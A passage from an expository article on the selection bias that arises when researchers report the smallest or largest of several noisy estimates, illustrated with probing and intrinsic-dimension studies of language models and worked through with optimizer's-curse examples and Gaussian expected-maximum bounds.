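# Selection bias from reporting the smallest of several noisy estimates, and the case for choosing the estimator in advance

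## Several estimates of one quantity, and the habit of reporting the best one

Researchers often have several ways to estimate one unknown quantity, and they often report the result that best suits their claim. Suppose that the true value is 10 and that five *estimators*, or rules for guessing the quantity from data, give 9.1, 10.4, 10.9, 9.7 and 10.2 on the same data. The mean of the five is 10.06, an error of 0.06. A researcher who wants a low number will prefer the smallest result, 9.1, which has an error of 0.9.

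A single miss could be bad luck. The trouble with the minimum is that on average it misses in the same direction, even if nothing is wrong with any of the five estimators. The *bias* of an estimator is the average of its estimates over repeated samples, minus the true value, and an estimator with zero bias is *unbiased*. Let all five be unbiased, and imagine drawing fresh data a thousand times. Each estimator's thousand results average about 10. The smallest of the five can never exceed the first estimator's result from the same data, and in many of the repetitions it lies below it. So the thousand minimums must average less than the first estimator's results do. With $X_1,\dots,X_5$ for the estimates and $E$ for the average over repeated samples,

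$$E[\min(X_1,\dots,X_5)] \le E[X_1] = 10.$$

The same inequality holds with any of the other four in place of $X_1$, so the two sides are equal only if all five estimators always agree.

This argument holds however the errors are distributed and whether or not the estimators err together. If the five errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the minimum exceeds 10 only when all five estimates do, which has probability 1/32. Estimators that use the same data usually share some of their errors, so in practice the minimum exceeds 10 more often than that, but its average is still below 10.

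The shortfall comes from random error. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its random error over repeated samples. If the standard errors were all zero, all five unbiased estimators would return exactly 10, and choosing among them would cause no shortfall.

A *ladder* is an ordered set of estimators of one quantity, and each estimator is a *rung*. For example, the rungs could be one method at increasing capacity. The *selected minimum* is the smallest estimate on the ladder, picked after the researcher has computed all of them on the same data, and *selection bias* here means the bias that this choice adds. Every result for the minimum holds for the maximum with the sign reversed, so a researcher who reports the highest of several accuracies has the same problem.

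### Why work on model internals produces ladders

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are its *activations*, which many papers call hidden states. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property from those activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property.

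In *Character Information in Language Models*, for example, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models sentences such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence' and trained probes to predict the quoted word's last letter. Each probe was a logistic regression, which adds up the activations with learned weights and turns the sums into probabilities. They fitted probes at 12 evenly spaced layers of each model, so one question about one model has 12 answers before the analyst varies anything else.

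Extra estimates take little computation. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, advise analysts to scan the layers of every model they study, and say this takes "one forward pass and a handful of probe fits", a forward pass being one run of the model over the text. An analyst with stored activations can get another estimate in the time it takes to refit a small regression, whereas a pollster has to pay for a second sample.

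The layer is only one of the settings that researchers can vary. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) joined the activations of several layers, tested the combinations of each size, and kept the one with the highest probe accuracy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) chose both a layer and a probe size, in its case the number of dimensions kept by a compression method called partial least squares. Researchers can also choose the metric, such as accuracy or *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. They can also vary the random seed, which fixes arbitrary details such as how the data split into training and test sets. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits (the parts of a network that supposedly produce a given behaviour), tests combinations of seven analytic choices, including the seed. Even a modest set of options,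 such as twelve layers, three probe sizes, two metrics and three seeds, gives 216 results.

Some methods produce a ladder of estimates by construction. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of activations is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, which can be far smaller than the number of values the network computes at a layer. A common estimator, GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), uses distances between neighbouring points. In a space of dimension $d$, the number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^d$, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance needed to reach them by about $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. GRIDE compares the distances to a nearer and a farther neighbour, often the $k/2$-th and the $k$-th, and infers $d$ from their ratio.

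The researcher has to choose $k$, the neighbourhood size. According to *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), identifying the dimension correctly requires estimates at different neighbourhood sizes. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, used six sizes from 16 to 512. A researcher can then choose $k$ by a rule that doesn't favour an estimate for being low or high. For example, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) picked a $k$ in the range where the estimate levels off, separately for each model, checkpoint and layer. If the researcher instead takes the lowest of the six estimates, the five-number example applies.

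### One quantity, several quantities, several tests

In the five-number example there is one true value, so the estimates differ only because of error. People often confuse this with a related problem, in which the estimates are of different quantities and someone picks the option with the best estimate, as a manager might when comparing investments. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this second problem its name and proposed a Bayesian adjustment for it.

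Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example, in which three alternatives all have a true value of zero. The three estimates are unbiased, independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of them averages 0.85, so a manager who takes it at face value should expect a disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. The arithmetic is the same for three estimators of one quantity, because the three true values are equal. By symmetry, the smallest of the three estimates averages 0.85 standard errors too low.

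Selection bias shrinks as the alternatives' true values move further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an expected disappointment of 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the first of these because of a simulation error.) With a gap of three, the best alternative has the highest estimate 98% of the time, so selection adds little bias to an unbiased estimate of its value. Bias doesn't shrink this way among unbiased estimators of one quantity, because they all have the same expected value and only their errors determine which estimate is selected.

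In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) points out that the option that looks best may well be the right one to pick, but its estimated payoff will be too high. Replying to a reader, he agrees that the winner's curse has a similar mathematical structure to the optimizer's curse. In the reader's example, several firms bid for one contract, each with its own error in estimating the cost, and the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated it. This example is closer to a ladder than the manager's is, because all the firms are estimating the cost of the same job and the lowest bid wins.

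The decision can suffer too when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is nearly exact and reads 50. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest reads 60, although each of those boxes holds 45 coins. Choosing the box labelled 60 therefore yields about five fewer coins than choosing the one labelled 50. Similarly, when standard errors vary across a ladder, the selected minimum tends to come from one of the noisier rungs.

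Running many significance tests causes a different problem, false positives. At the usual 5% level, 24 independent tests on data without any signal produce at least one false positive 71% of the time. Hai and Li measured this rate for families of 24 probe tests on signal-free data and got 83 to 95%, because their uncalibrated test erred more often than its nominal 5%. A calibrated test with a threshold 24 times stricter brought the rate down to 3% or less. This correction limits false positives, but the best of the 24 scores remains just as inflated.

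Each layer has its own true AUROC, so the kind of selection involved in choosing the best layer depends on what the researcher claims. If the researcher claims that layer 8 in particular carries information about gender, and reports that layer's score, they have picked among different quantities and face the optimizer's curse. If they claim that the *model* carries the information, and use the score to measure how much, the layer is a setting of the estimator. Only in this second case does the sweep produce several estimates of one quantity.

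The differences between layers are usually not all noise. Hai and Li compared the layers of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, two small and older language models, on text in which only 30% of the inputs mentioned a demographic group. The best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points. For the same two models, the standard deviation of scores across random seeds was 0.6 to 1.4 points, so a gain of 0.9 could easily be luck, but a gain of 6.0 must be mostly real. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) warns more generally that "the best of 29 layers looks good by chance".

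Estimates at different neighbourhood sizes can also measure different quantities. Osman and colleagues held their sample at 10,000 activations, each taken at the final word of a passage, and varied how many different nouns those final words included. With 100 nouns, there are 100 activations per noun. At $k=16$, a point's neighbours can all be instances of the same noun, and the estimate then describes how one word's activations vary with context. At $k=512$, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares must be other nouns, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. Repeated samples gave nearly identical results at a given setting, so the differences between neighbourhood sizes in that study are mostly real. A researcher who reports the lowest estimate as "the" dimension has changed which quantity is being estimated, which is a worse error than selection bias and one that more data will not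 shrink. Replacing GRIDE with another method does not solve the problem because, as *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) notes, the common dimension estimators rest on different assumptions and are not directly comparable.

### Which result counts as favourable

Low losses and high accuracies look like the obvious things to want, but the favourable direction depends on the claim. Hai and Li open with an auditor who must say whether a language model encodes gender stereotypes. Her probe scores an AUROC of 1.0 on matched sentence pairs, 0.70 on a realistic corpus and 0.55 on a small sample with few gendered sentences. An auditor out to expose the model would pick 1.0, and one hoping to certify it would pick 0.55. (The three scores come from three data sets, so they are not rungs of one ladder. The temptation is the same.)

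The same selection rule can raise some numbers in a paper and lower others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on textbook-style medical text and tests them on four registers, or styles of writing. For each model and register, its main results use the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out data. This raises each AUROC and also makes the probes look steadier across registers. The average gap between registers is 0.095 under this rule and 0.160 when the researchers choose the layer using textbook data alone. Some of that difference may be genuine, because some layers may handle unfamiliar styles better than others. The paper reports both figures, but the 0.160 is the one a reader needs to judge how a probe will do on a style for which there was no data when the layer was chosen.

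The settings can matter far more than sampling noise. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares two ways of locating a vector injected into a model's activations, a probe and the model's own answer. At one fixed setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%, which suggests that the model reports much less than its activations contain. When the injection setting was chosen to suit the model's answers, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The paper presents both figures and discloses that the researchers chose the fixed setting after looking at the full sweep.

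Researchers can do this without intending to deceive anyone. The subtitle of Gelman and Loken's essay on the "garden of forking paths", which *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites, warns that multiple comparisons can be a problem "even when there is no 'fishing expedition'". *The Confidence Manifold* chose its layer and probe size by AUROC on held-out folds, and describes this as a guard against information leaking from the selection. Scoring on held-out data avoids rewarding a probe that has memorised its training data, but if the winning score is also the one published, it is still the largest of several noisy estimates.

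Some papers acknowledge this bias. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) notes "a mild optimistic bias" in a metric taken at its best layer. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, gives a confidence interval for the probe at each layer and warns that the intervals do not account for picking the best of many layers.

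## How large the bias is in theory

The argument from the opening example also works when some rungs are biased and their expected values differ. It takes two lines:

$$\min(X_1,\dots,X_k)\le X_j \quad\text{for every rung } j,$$

$$\text{so}\quad E[\min(X_1,\dots,X_k)]\le \min(E[X_1],\dots,E[X_k]).$$

The smallest of several noisy estimates is, on average, at or below the lowest of their expected values. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the corresponding result for companies that test two versions of a product and adopt the one with the higher average. That higher average is, in expectation, at or above the larger of the two expected values. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and applies it to the maximum, which is convex.

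With two rungs the size of the gap has a simple exact form. The smaller of two numbers equals their mean minus half the distance between them, so

$$E[\min(X_1,X_2)]=\tfrac12\big(E[X_1]+E[X_2]\big)-\tfrac12E|X_1-X_2|.$$

The *shortfall* is the true value minus the expected minimum of the estimates. For two unbiased estimators, it is half their average absolute difference, whatever the distribution of their errors. If they differ by 0.4 on average, their minimum is 0.2 too low on average. The rest of this section assumes normal errors, because the shortfall then has known values for more than two estimators too.

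### Independent rungs with equal standard errors

For $k$ independent, unbiased, normally distributed estimates with the same standard error $s$, the minimum exceeds a value $t$ only if all $k$ estimates do. This has probability $(1-F(t))^k$, where $F(t)$ is the probability that a single estimate is at most $t$. Differentiating gives the density of the minimum, $k f(t)(1-F(t))^{k-1}$, where $f$ is the density of one estimate, and the expected minimum is the average of $t$ under that density. *Minima and Maxima*, a textbook chapter, works through the opposite case, the maximum, using an auction. Four bidders each make an unbiased guess at the value of a $10 item, with a standard deviation of $1, and bid their guess. The winning bid averages $11.03.

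For most $k$ the average has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by numerical integration. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for up to 200 draws. The table gives some of them, along with an upper bound derived below.

| Rungs $k$ | Shortfall, in standard errors | Upper bound $\sqrt{2\log k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
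| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 |

The expected shortfall is the table's value multiplied by the standard error. The five estimates in the opening example have a standard deviation of 0.69, so if their errors are independent, the expected shortfall is about 1.16 × 0.69 = 0.80. The researcher who reported 9.1 missed by 0.9, which is close to that.

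A similar calculation gives the possible effect of luck on Hai and Li's comparison of layers. If the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small or BERT-base were equally good, with independent errors and one seed per score, the highest-scoring layer would beat the last one by 1.63 standard deviations on average. Given the variation that Hai and Li measured across seeds, selection alone would produce a gain of 1.0 to 2.3 AUROC points.

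The upper bound, with $\log$ for the natural logarithm, is

$$\text{shortfall}\le s\sqrt{2\log k}.$$

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof for the maximum. Let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, let $M$ be the largest of them, and choose any positive number $\delta$. By Jensen's inequality, $\exp(\delta E[M])\le E[\exp(\delta M)]$. The exponential of the largest error is one term in the sum of all the exponentials, and the other terms are positive, so

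$$\exp(\delta E[M])\le \sum_{i=1}^{k}E[\exp(\delta X_i)]=k\exp(\delta^2s^2/2).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\delta$ gives $E[M]\le \log k/\delta+\delta s^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta=\sqrt{2\log k}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2\log k}$. Normal errors are symmetric, so the same bound holds for the minimum. The proof does not assume that the errors are independent, so the bound applies even to ladders whose correlations are unknown.

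It is a loose bound for short ladders. At $k=2$ it is about twice the true value, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a correction for independent errors,

$$\frac{\text{shortfall}}{s}\approx\sqrt{2\log k}-\frac{\log\log k+\log(4\pi)-2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\log k}},$$

with $\gamma\approx0.577$. At $k=100$ this gives 2.56, against a true value of 2.51. For quick calculation, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer $(0.942+0.2069\log\log k)^4$, which works from two draws to a hundred million and gives 2.50 at $k=100$.

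The shortfall still grows at the rate $\sqrt{\log k}$. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* also cites a lower bound for independent errors, $s\sqrt{\log k}/\sqrt{\pi\log2}$, which is exact at $k=2$ and gives 1.45 standard errors at $k=100$. The true shortfall therefore lies between two multiples of $\sqrt{\log k}$.

The bias grows very slowly with the number of estimators. Doubling a ladder from 100 to 200 rungs adds 0.24 standard errors, so a researcher who has forgotten which number they tried can still estimate the bias fairly well. Even ten billion independent rungs would have a shortfall of only about 6.45 standard errors. Scanning all 66 pairs of twelve layers, rather than the twelve layers, raises the upper bound from 2.23 to 2.89. The first few estimators add the most bias. Going from one to three adds 0.85 standard errors, more than the 0.64 added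 by going from 20 to 100, so a researcher can't dismiss the bias by saying they tried only a few settings.

### Rungs that share their errors

Independent errors are a poor assumption for most ladders. Smith and Winkler's original paper, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has a small example of the effect of correlation. Two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the larger estimate is biased upwards. If the errors are identical, the larger estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the bias is zero. The same holds for the smaller estimate, except that its bias under independent errors is downwards.

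For normal errors with a correlation of $r$ between every pair of rungs, the reduction has an exact size. Split each estimate into the true value $\theta$, an error that all rungs share, and an error of its own:

$$X_i=\theta+s\sqrt r\,Z_0+s\sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i.$$

Here $Z_0,Z_1,\dots,Z_k$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $r$ is between 0 and 1. The variance of each estimate is $s^2r+s^2(1-r)=s^2$, as it should be. Two rungs have only the $Z_0$ term in common, so their correlation is $r$. The shared error moves every rung by the same amount and therefore can't affect which one is lowest:

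$$\min_iX_i=\theta+s\sqrt r\,Z_0+s\sqrt{1-r}\,\min_iZ_i.$$

The shared term averages zero, so the shortfall is the table entry multiplied by $s\sqrt{1-r}$. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses the same split to bound the maximum of equally correlated normal variables.

With five rungs and $r=0.9$, the factor is $\sqrt{0.1}=0.316$, so the shortfall falls from 1.16 to 0.37 standard errors. Because of the square root, the correlation must be high to reduce the bias this much. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves 71% of the bias, and halving the bias requires a correlation of 0.75. If the 216 combinations of settings described earlier were independent estimates on a common scale, their shortfall would be about 2.77 standard errors. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be 0.88, close to the shortfall for three independent rungs.

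Rungs are usually correlated because they use the same sample. If a test set of 500 sentences contains an unusual number of ambiguous ones, or if 20 of its labels are wrong, the probes at layers 6, 7 and 8 will all score lower. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so their probes tend to fail on the same sentences. Smith and Winkler expected positive correlation in business decisions for a similar reason, since an analyst who compares several strategies for one research project may use the same guess at the chance of technical success in all of them.

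Estimates computed from the same data aren't necessarily highly correlated. With a neighbourhood size of 16, the dimension estimator GRIDE uses the ratio of the distances to a point's 8th and 16th neighbours, and with a size of 32 it uses the ratio for the 16th and 32nd. Where the density of points is uniform, the two ratios at a single point are statistically independent, because the distance to the 16th neighbour carries no information about where the closer neighbours lie relative to it. The final estimates pool many points with overlapping neighbourhoods, so they may still be somewhat correlated. An analyst can measure this correlation by recomputing the estimates for every neighbourhood size on many random subsamples.

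Correlations usually differ from pair to pair. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* gives a comparison result, which it calls Slepian's lemma, that covers this case. For two sets of normal errors with mean zero, if the mean squared difference between every pair in one set is no larger than for the matching pair in the other, the first set's expected maximum is no larger either. For rungs with equal standard errors $s$, the mean squared difference between two errors with correlation $r$ is $2s^2(1-r)$. The shortfall of a ladder with unequal correlations therefore lies between those of two equally correlated ladders, one with its highest correlation and one with its lowest (if the lowest is at least zero). For five rungs with correlations between 0.8 and 0.95, the shortfall is between 0.26 and 0.52 standard errors.

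### Rungs with different expectations or standard errors

For two rungs there is an exact formula that allows for different expectations, different standard errors and correlation all together. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published it for the maximum, along with approximations for more than two variables, and *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) writes out both the mean and the variance. Changing the signs gives the minimum. Let the rungs have expectations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $r$. The standard deviation of their difference is

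$$a=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2rs_1s_2},$$

and with $\alpha=(\mu_1-\mu_2)/a$,

$$E[\min(X_1,X_2)]=\mu_1\Phi(-\alpha)+\mu_2\Phi(\alpha)-a\,\varphi(\alpha).$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\varphi$ is the variable's density. $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the probability that rung 2 has the lower estimate. The first two terms sum to the average of the two rungs' expectations, weighted by the probability that each has the lower estimate. The last term is the additional drop from choosing a rung when its error is low.

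Suppose that the true value is 0, that one rung is unbiased and that the other has an expectation of −0.5. Both have a standard error of 1 and their errors are independent. Then $a=1.414$ and $\alpha=0.354$, so $\Phi(\alpha)=0.638$ and $\varphi(\alpha)=0.375$, and

$$E[\min]=0\times0.362-0.5\times0.638-1.414\times0.375\approx-0.85.$$

How much of this 0.85 is due to selection depends on the comparison. For experiments in which the highest average wins, Berman and colleagues define a *global* winner's curse, which compares the winning estimate with the true mean of the best option, and a *selective* winner's curse, which compares it with the true mean of the option that won. When the lowest estimate is selected instead, it is on average 0.35 below the expectation of the lower rung and 0.53 below the expectation of the rung that supplied it. These differ by 0.18 because the unbiased rung, whose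 expectation is 0.5 higher, supplies the minimum 36% of the time. A manager about to adopt the winning product needs the selective figure to forecast how far sales will fall short of the estimate. For a researcher with a ladder, the relevant error is the whole 0.85, because the goal is to estimate the one true value of 0.

If the two rungs have the same expectation, $\alpha$ is zero and the shortfall is $a/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40a$. With independent errors and standard errors of 1 and 3, $a=\sqrt{10}$ and the shortfall is 1.26, compared with 0.56 when both standard errors are 1. Each rung still has the smaller estimate half the time, because the difference between the two estimates is equally likely to be positive or negative, however noisy either of them is.

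When three or more estimators have equal expectations and independent errors, the noisiest one gives the lowest estimate most often. Its errors are the largest, so its estimate tends to fall either below or above all the others. With standard errors of 1, 1 and 3, the noisy estimator is lowest 43% of the time and each precise one 29%. As the noisy estimator's standard error increases further, its share approaches one half but can't exceed it, because its estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

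*A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* gives the exact result for three independent normal variables with any means and variances. If the means are equal, the formula reduces to half the sum of the shortfalls of the three possible pairs. This is 0.85 when all three standard errors are 1, and 1.54 when one of them is 3. A rung that uses a ninth of the data has three times the standard error, so one such rung makes a three-rung ladder as biased as a ladder of ten rungs with standard errors of 1. The paper also gives a more extreme example, with 49 standard normal variables and a fiftieth whose mean is 0.1. Raising the fiftieth variable's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the expected maximum from 2.25 to 5.26. Adding one rough estimate to a long ladder can therefore increase the bias more than adding dozens of careful ones.

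### What more data removes

So far the biased rung has been described by its expectation alone. Writing each estimate as the truth plus two kinds of error makes the effect of sample size clearer:

$$X_i=\theta+b_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

The offset $b_i$ is the rung's own bias, which can arise when the data violate one of the method's assumptions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error with mean zero. As the sample grows, the random error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, while in the simplest case the offset does not change. The minimum therefore converges to $\theta$ plus the lowest offset.

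In the example with offsets of 0 and −0.5, Clark's formula gives the following expected minimums as the data increase.

| Amount of data | Standard error of each rung | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 1 | −0.85 |
| 4 times as much | 0.5 | −0.60 |
| 16 times as much | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| 100 times as much | 0.1 | −0.50 |

The part of the error that comes from noise has almost gone once the standard error is half the gap between the offsets. The remaining −0.5 stays however much data the researcher collects, even though one rung on this ladder is unbiased and would have converged to the truth. The average of the two rungs would converge to −0.25, so averaging doesn't cure a fixed offset either. (If every offset were zero or positive, the lowest would be the closest to the truth, as happens when each rung is an upper bound.)

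With more data, the noise part disappears both because the standard error shrinks and because the best option wins more often. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options show how much each contributes. When the true values are 0.4 standard errors apart, the expected disappointment, measured against the true value of the winning option, is 0.78 standard errors. With 25 times as much data, each standard error is a fifth as large, so the same true values are 2.0 standard errors apart. The expected disappointment is then 0.21 of the new standard errors, or 0.04 of the old ones. The smaller standard error alone would have reduced it only to 0.16 of the old ones. The rest of the reduction comes from the best option winning 92% of the time instead of 50%.

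de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, track how this bias builds up one observation at a time. They consider $K$ models that a researcher scores on the same data, and keep a running total of each model's scores with its true mean subtracted. If the totals stand at $u_1,\dots,u_K$ and the next observation will add random amounts $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$, the *selection premium* is

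$$\varphi_K(u)=E\big[\max_k(u_k+Y_k)\big]-\max_k u_k.$$

The average premium is the average gain from choosing the leader after one more observation instead of committing to the current leader. If all the models have equal true means, the expected maximum of the totals after $n$ observations is the sum of the $n$ average premiums. This holds because each premium is by definition the expected change in the maximum at that step, and the changes add up to the final value.

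Suppose that two equally good models start level, and that each independently gains or loses one point at every observation with equal probability. After one observation, the higher total is +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.5. Half the time the models are still level, and the second observation then adds another 0.5 to the expected higher total. The other half of the time, one model leads by two points. The other can catch up but not overtake it in one step, so the second observation adds nothing on average. Across both cases the second observation adds 0.25, which brings the expected higher total to 0.75. The bias in the average score is the expected higher total divided by the number of observations, so it falls from 0.5 after one observation to 0.375 after two.

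The premium is never negative. It is largest when the models are tied and zero when no possible next observation could change the leader. For normal scores with equal true means, de la Pena and colleagues prove that the bias of the total grows exactly in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ gives the bias of the average score, which therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$. This agrees with the table of shortfalls because the standard error of an average falls at the same rate. With five independent models and a standard deviation of 1 per observation, increasing $n$ from 100 to 400 raises the bias of the total from 11.6 to 23.3 and lowers the bias of the average from 0.116 to 0.058.

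The first fraction $\alpha$ of the data generates a fraction $\sqrt\alpha$ of the bias in the total. This holds in large samples for any scores with finite variance. For example, the first 1% of the observations generates 10% of the bias, and the first quarter generates half. From the 26th observation on, each observation adds less than 10% of the bias that the first one added, regardless of the number of models or their correlations.

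De la Pena and colleagues infer that selection bias is mainly a small-sample problem, which is right for average scores. For total scores, their square-root law implies that when the models are equally good, the first 100 of 10,000 observations contribute only 10% of the bias. Equally good models keep overtaking one another, so no permanent leader emerges. This contradicts their claim that the bias accumulates mostly in about the first $\sqrt n$ observations, after which a leader emerges and the growth effectively stops. Their description does fit models that really differ, because the best one's lead grows in proportion to $n$ while the random differences grow only as $\sqrt n$.

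They show that the expected excess over the best model's true total is never larger with unequal means than with equal ones. Likewise, in the two-rung example, the expected minimum is 0.35 below the lower rung's expectation, compared with 0.56 for two rungs with equal expectations. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) applies the idea to clinical trials that compare several doses of a drug, and uses the case of equal doses as its reference. A researcher who doesn't know the offsets can likewise treat the shortfall for unbiased rungs as an upper limit on how far selection pushes the minimum below the lowest rung's expectation. It is not a limit on the distance from the truth, which also includes the offset.

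De la Pena and colleagues also give an upper bound on the total for any sample size, $\sqrt{2n\lambda\log K}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the scores' covariance matrix. Their simulations with independent scores match the predicted growth in both $n$ and $K$. The bound can be loose when models are correlated. With five models, variances of 1 and correlations of 0.9, $\lambda$ is 4.6 and the bound on the average score is 3.85 standard errors, while the actual bias is 0.37. Replacing $\lambda$ with the largest single variance, which their proof permits, lowers the bound to the 1.79 in the table of shortfalls.

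### Spread and total error

The minimum varies less from sample to sample than a single estimate does, because it can be very high only if every estimate is high. Its standard deviation is 0.67 standard errors for five independent estimates and 0.43 for 100. A researcher who repeats the whole analysis on fresh samples, including the selection, will see the reported number become more stable as the number of estimates grows, and may take this as a sign of accuracy.

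An estimator's *mean squared error* is its average squared distance from the true value, which equals its squared bias plus its variance. Some bias can therefore be worth accepting if it comes with a large enough reduction in variance. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three ways to estimate the best score a researcher should expect from a given number of tuning runs of a language model. In their simulations, the unbiased estimator varied the most and a slightly biased one had the lowest mean squared error. When they resampled 100 real tuning runs for each of two text classifiers, the unbiased estimator ranked the worse classifier first more often than either biased estimator did.

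The bias from selecting the minimum doesn't bring a comparable gain in accuracy. In the table below, the estimates are independent and unbiased, and a single estimate has a mean squared error of 1. The last column shows how often the true value falls within the usual 95% interval, which is the minimum plus or minus 1.96 times its own standard deviation.

| Rungs | Standard deviation of the minimum | Mean squared error of the minimum | Mean squared error of the mean of the rungs | Intervals containing the truth |
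|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 2.71 | 0.10 | 26% |

With two unbiased rungs, choosing the smaller estimate reduces the variance by exactly the square of the bias it introduces, so the mean squared error is the same as for a single rung, but part of the error is now systematic. The mean squared error is unchanged because the squared errors of the smaller and larger estimates add up to those of the two original estimates, and by symmetry the smaller and larger have equal squared errors on average. With three or more rungs, the minimum has a larger mean squared error than a single rung picked blindly. The mean of the rungs has a mean squared error of only $1/k$, because independent errors partly cancel.

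Correlation between the errors makes these differences much smaller. Splitting each error into a shared and a separate part gives a mean squared error of $r+(1-r)m$ for the minimum, where $r$ is the correlation and $m$ is the value in the table. For five rungs with a correlation of 0.9, the mean squared error is 1.08 for the minimum and 0.92 for the mean of the five. Neither selecting nor averaging changes the total error much in this case, because nearly all of the error is common to every rung.

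When estimators have fixed offsets, reporting the smallest estimate can be less accurate than always using the biased estimator, even with only two to choose from. In the example with offsets of 0 and −0.5 and standard errors of 1, the mean squared error is 1.00 for the unbiased estimator, 1.25 for the biased one, and 1.42 for the smaller of the two estimates.

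## When the smallest estimate is the right one to report

The selected minimum is a sensible number to report when every estimator on the ladder is too high on average. Suppose the true value is 10 and three estimators have expected values of 10.6, 10.1 and 10.3. Each expected value is an upper bound on the truth, so the lowest, 10.1, is the most informative. The researcher doesn't have to know the size of each estimator's bias, only that none of the biases is negative. Economists use bounds like these for quantities their data can't pin down exactly, such as the effect of schooling on earnings. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, gave them that name because the truth lies in the intersection of the ranges that the separate bounds allow.

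### The loss of a probe as an upper bound

The *log loss* of a probe that outputs probabilities is the average, over examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a probe that always assigns the correct label a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. The *conditional entropy* of the label given the activations is the lowest expected loss any probe could have, and only a probe that outputs the true probabilities reaches it.

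For example, suppose that whenever a certain activation pattern occurs, the word is a noun 90% of the time and a verb otherwise. A probe that outputs 90% has an expected loss of 0.469 bits on these words, and one that outputs 80% has 0.522. In general, with $T$ for the label, $R$ for the activations, $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the probe's,

$$E[-\log q(T\mid R)] = H(T\mid R) + E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

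$H(T\mid R)$ is the conditional entropy. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Every probe's expected loss is therefore an upper bound on the conditional entropy, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this equation to argue for using the best-performing probe. They held that probing should estimate the *mutual information* between activations and label, which is the label's entropy minus its conditional entropy given the activations. Subtracting a probe's expected loss from the label's entropy gives a lower bound on this information, so they advised researchers to use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. In their English data, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy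 of 3.61 bits, and their best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore contain at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits, apart from sampling error.

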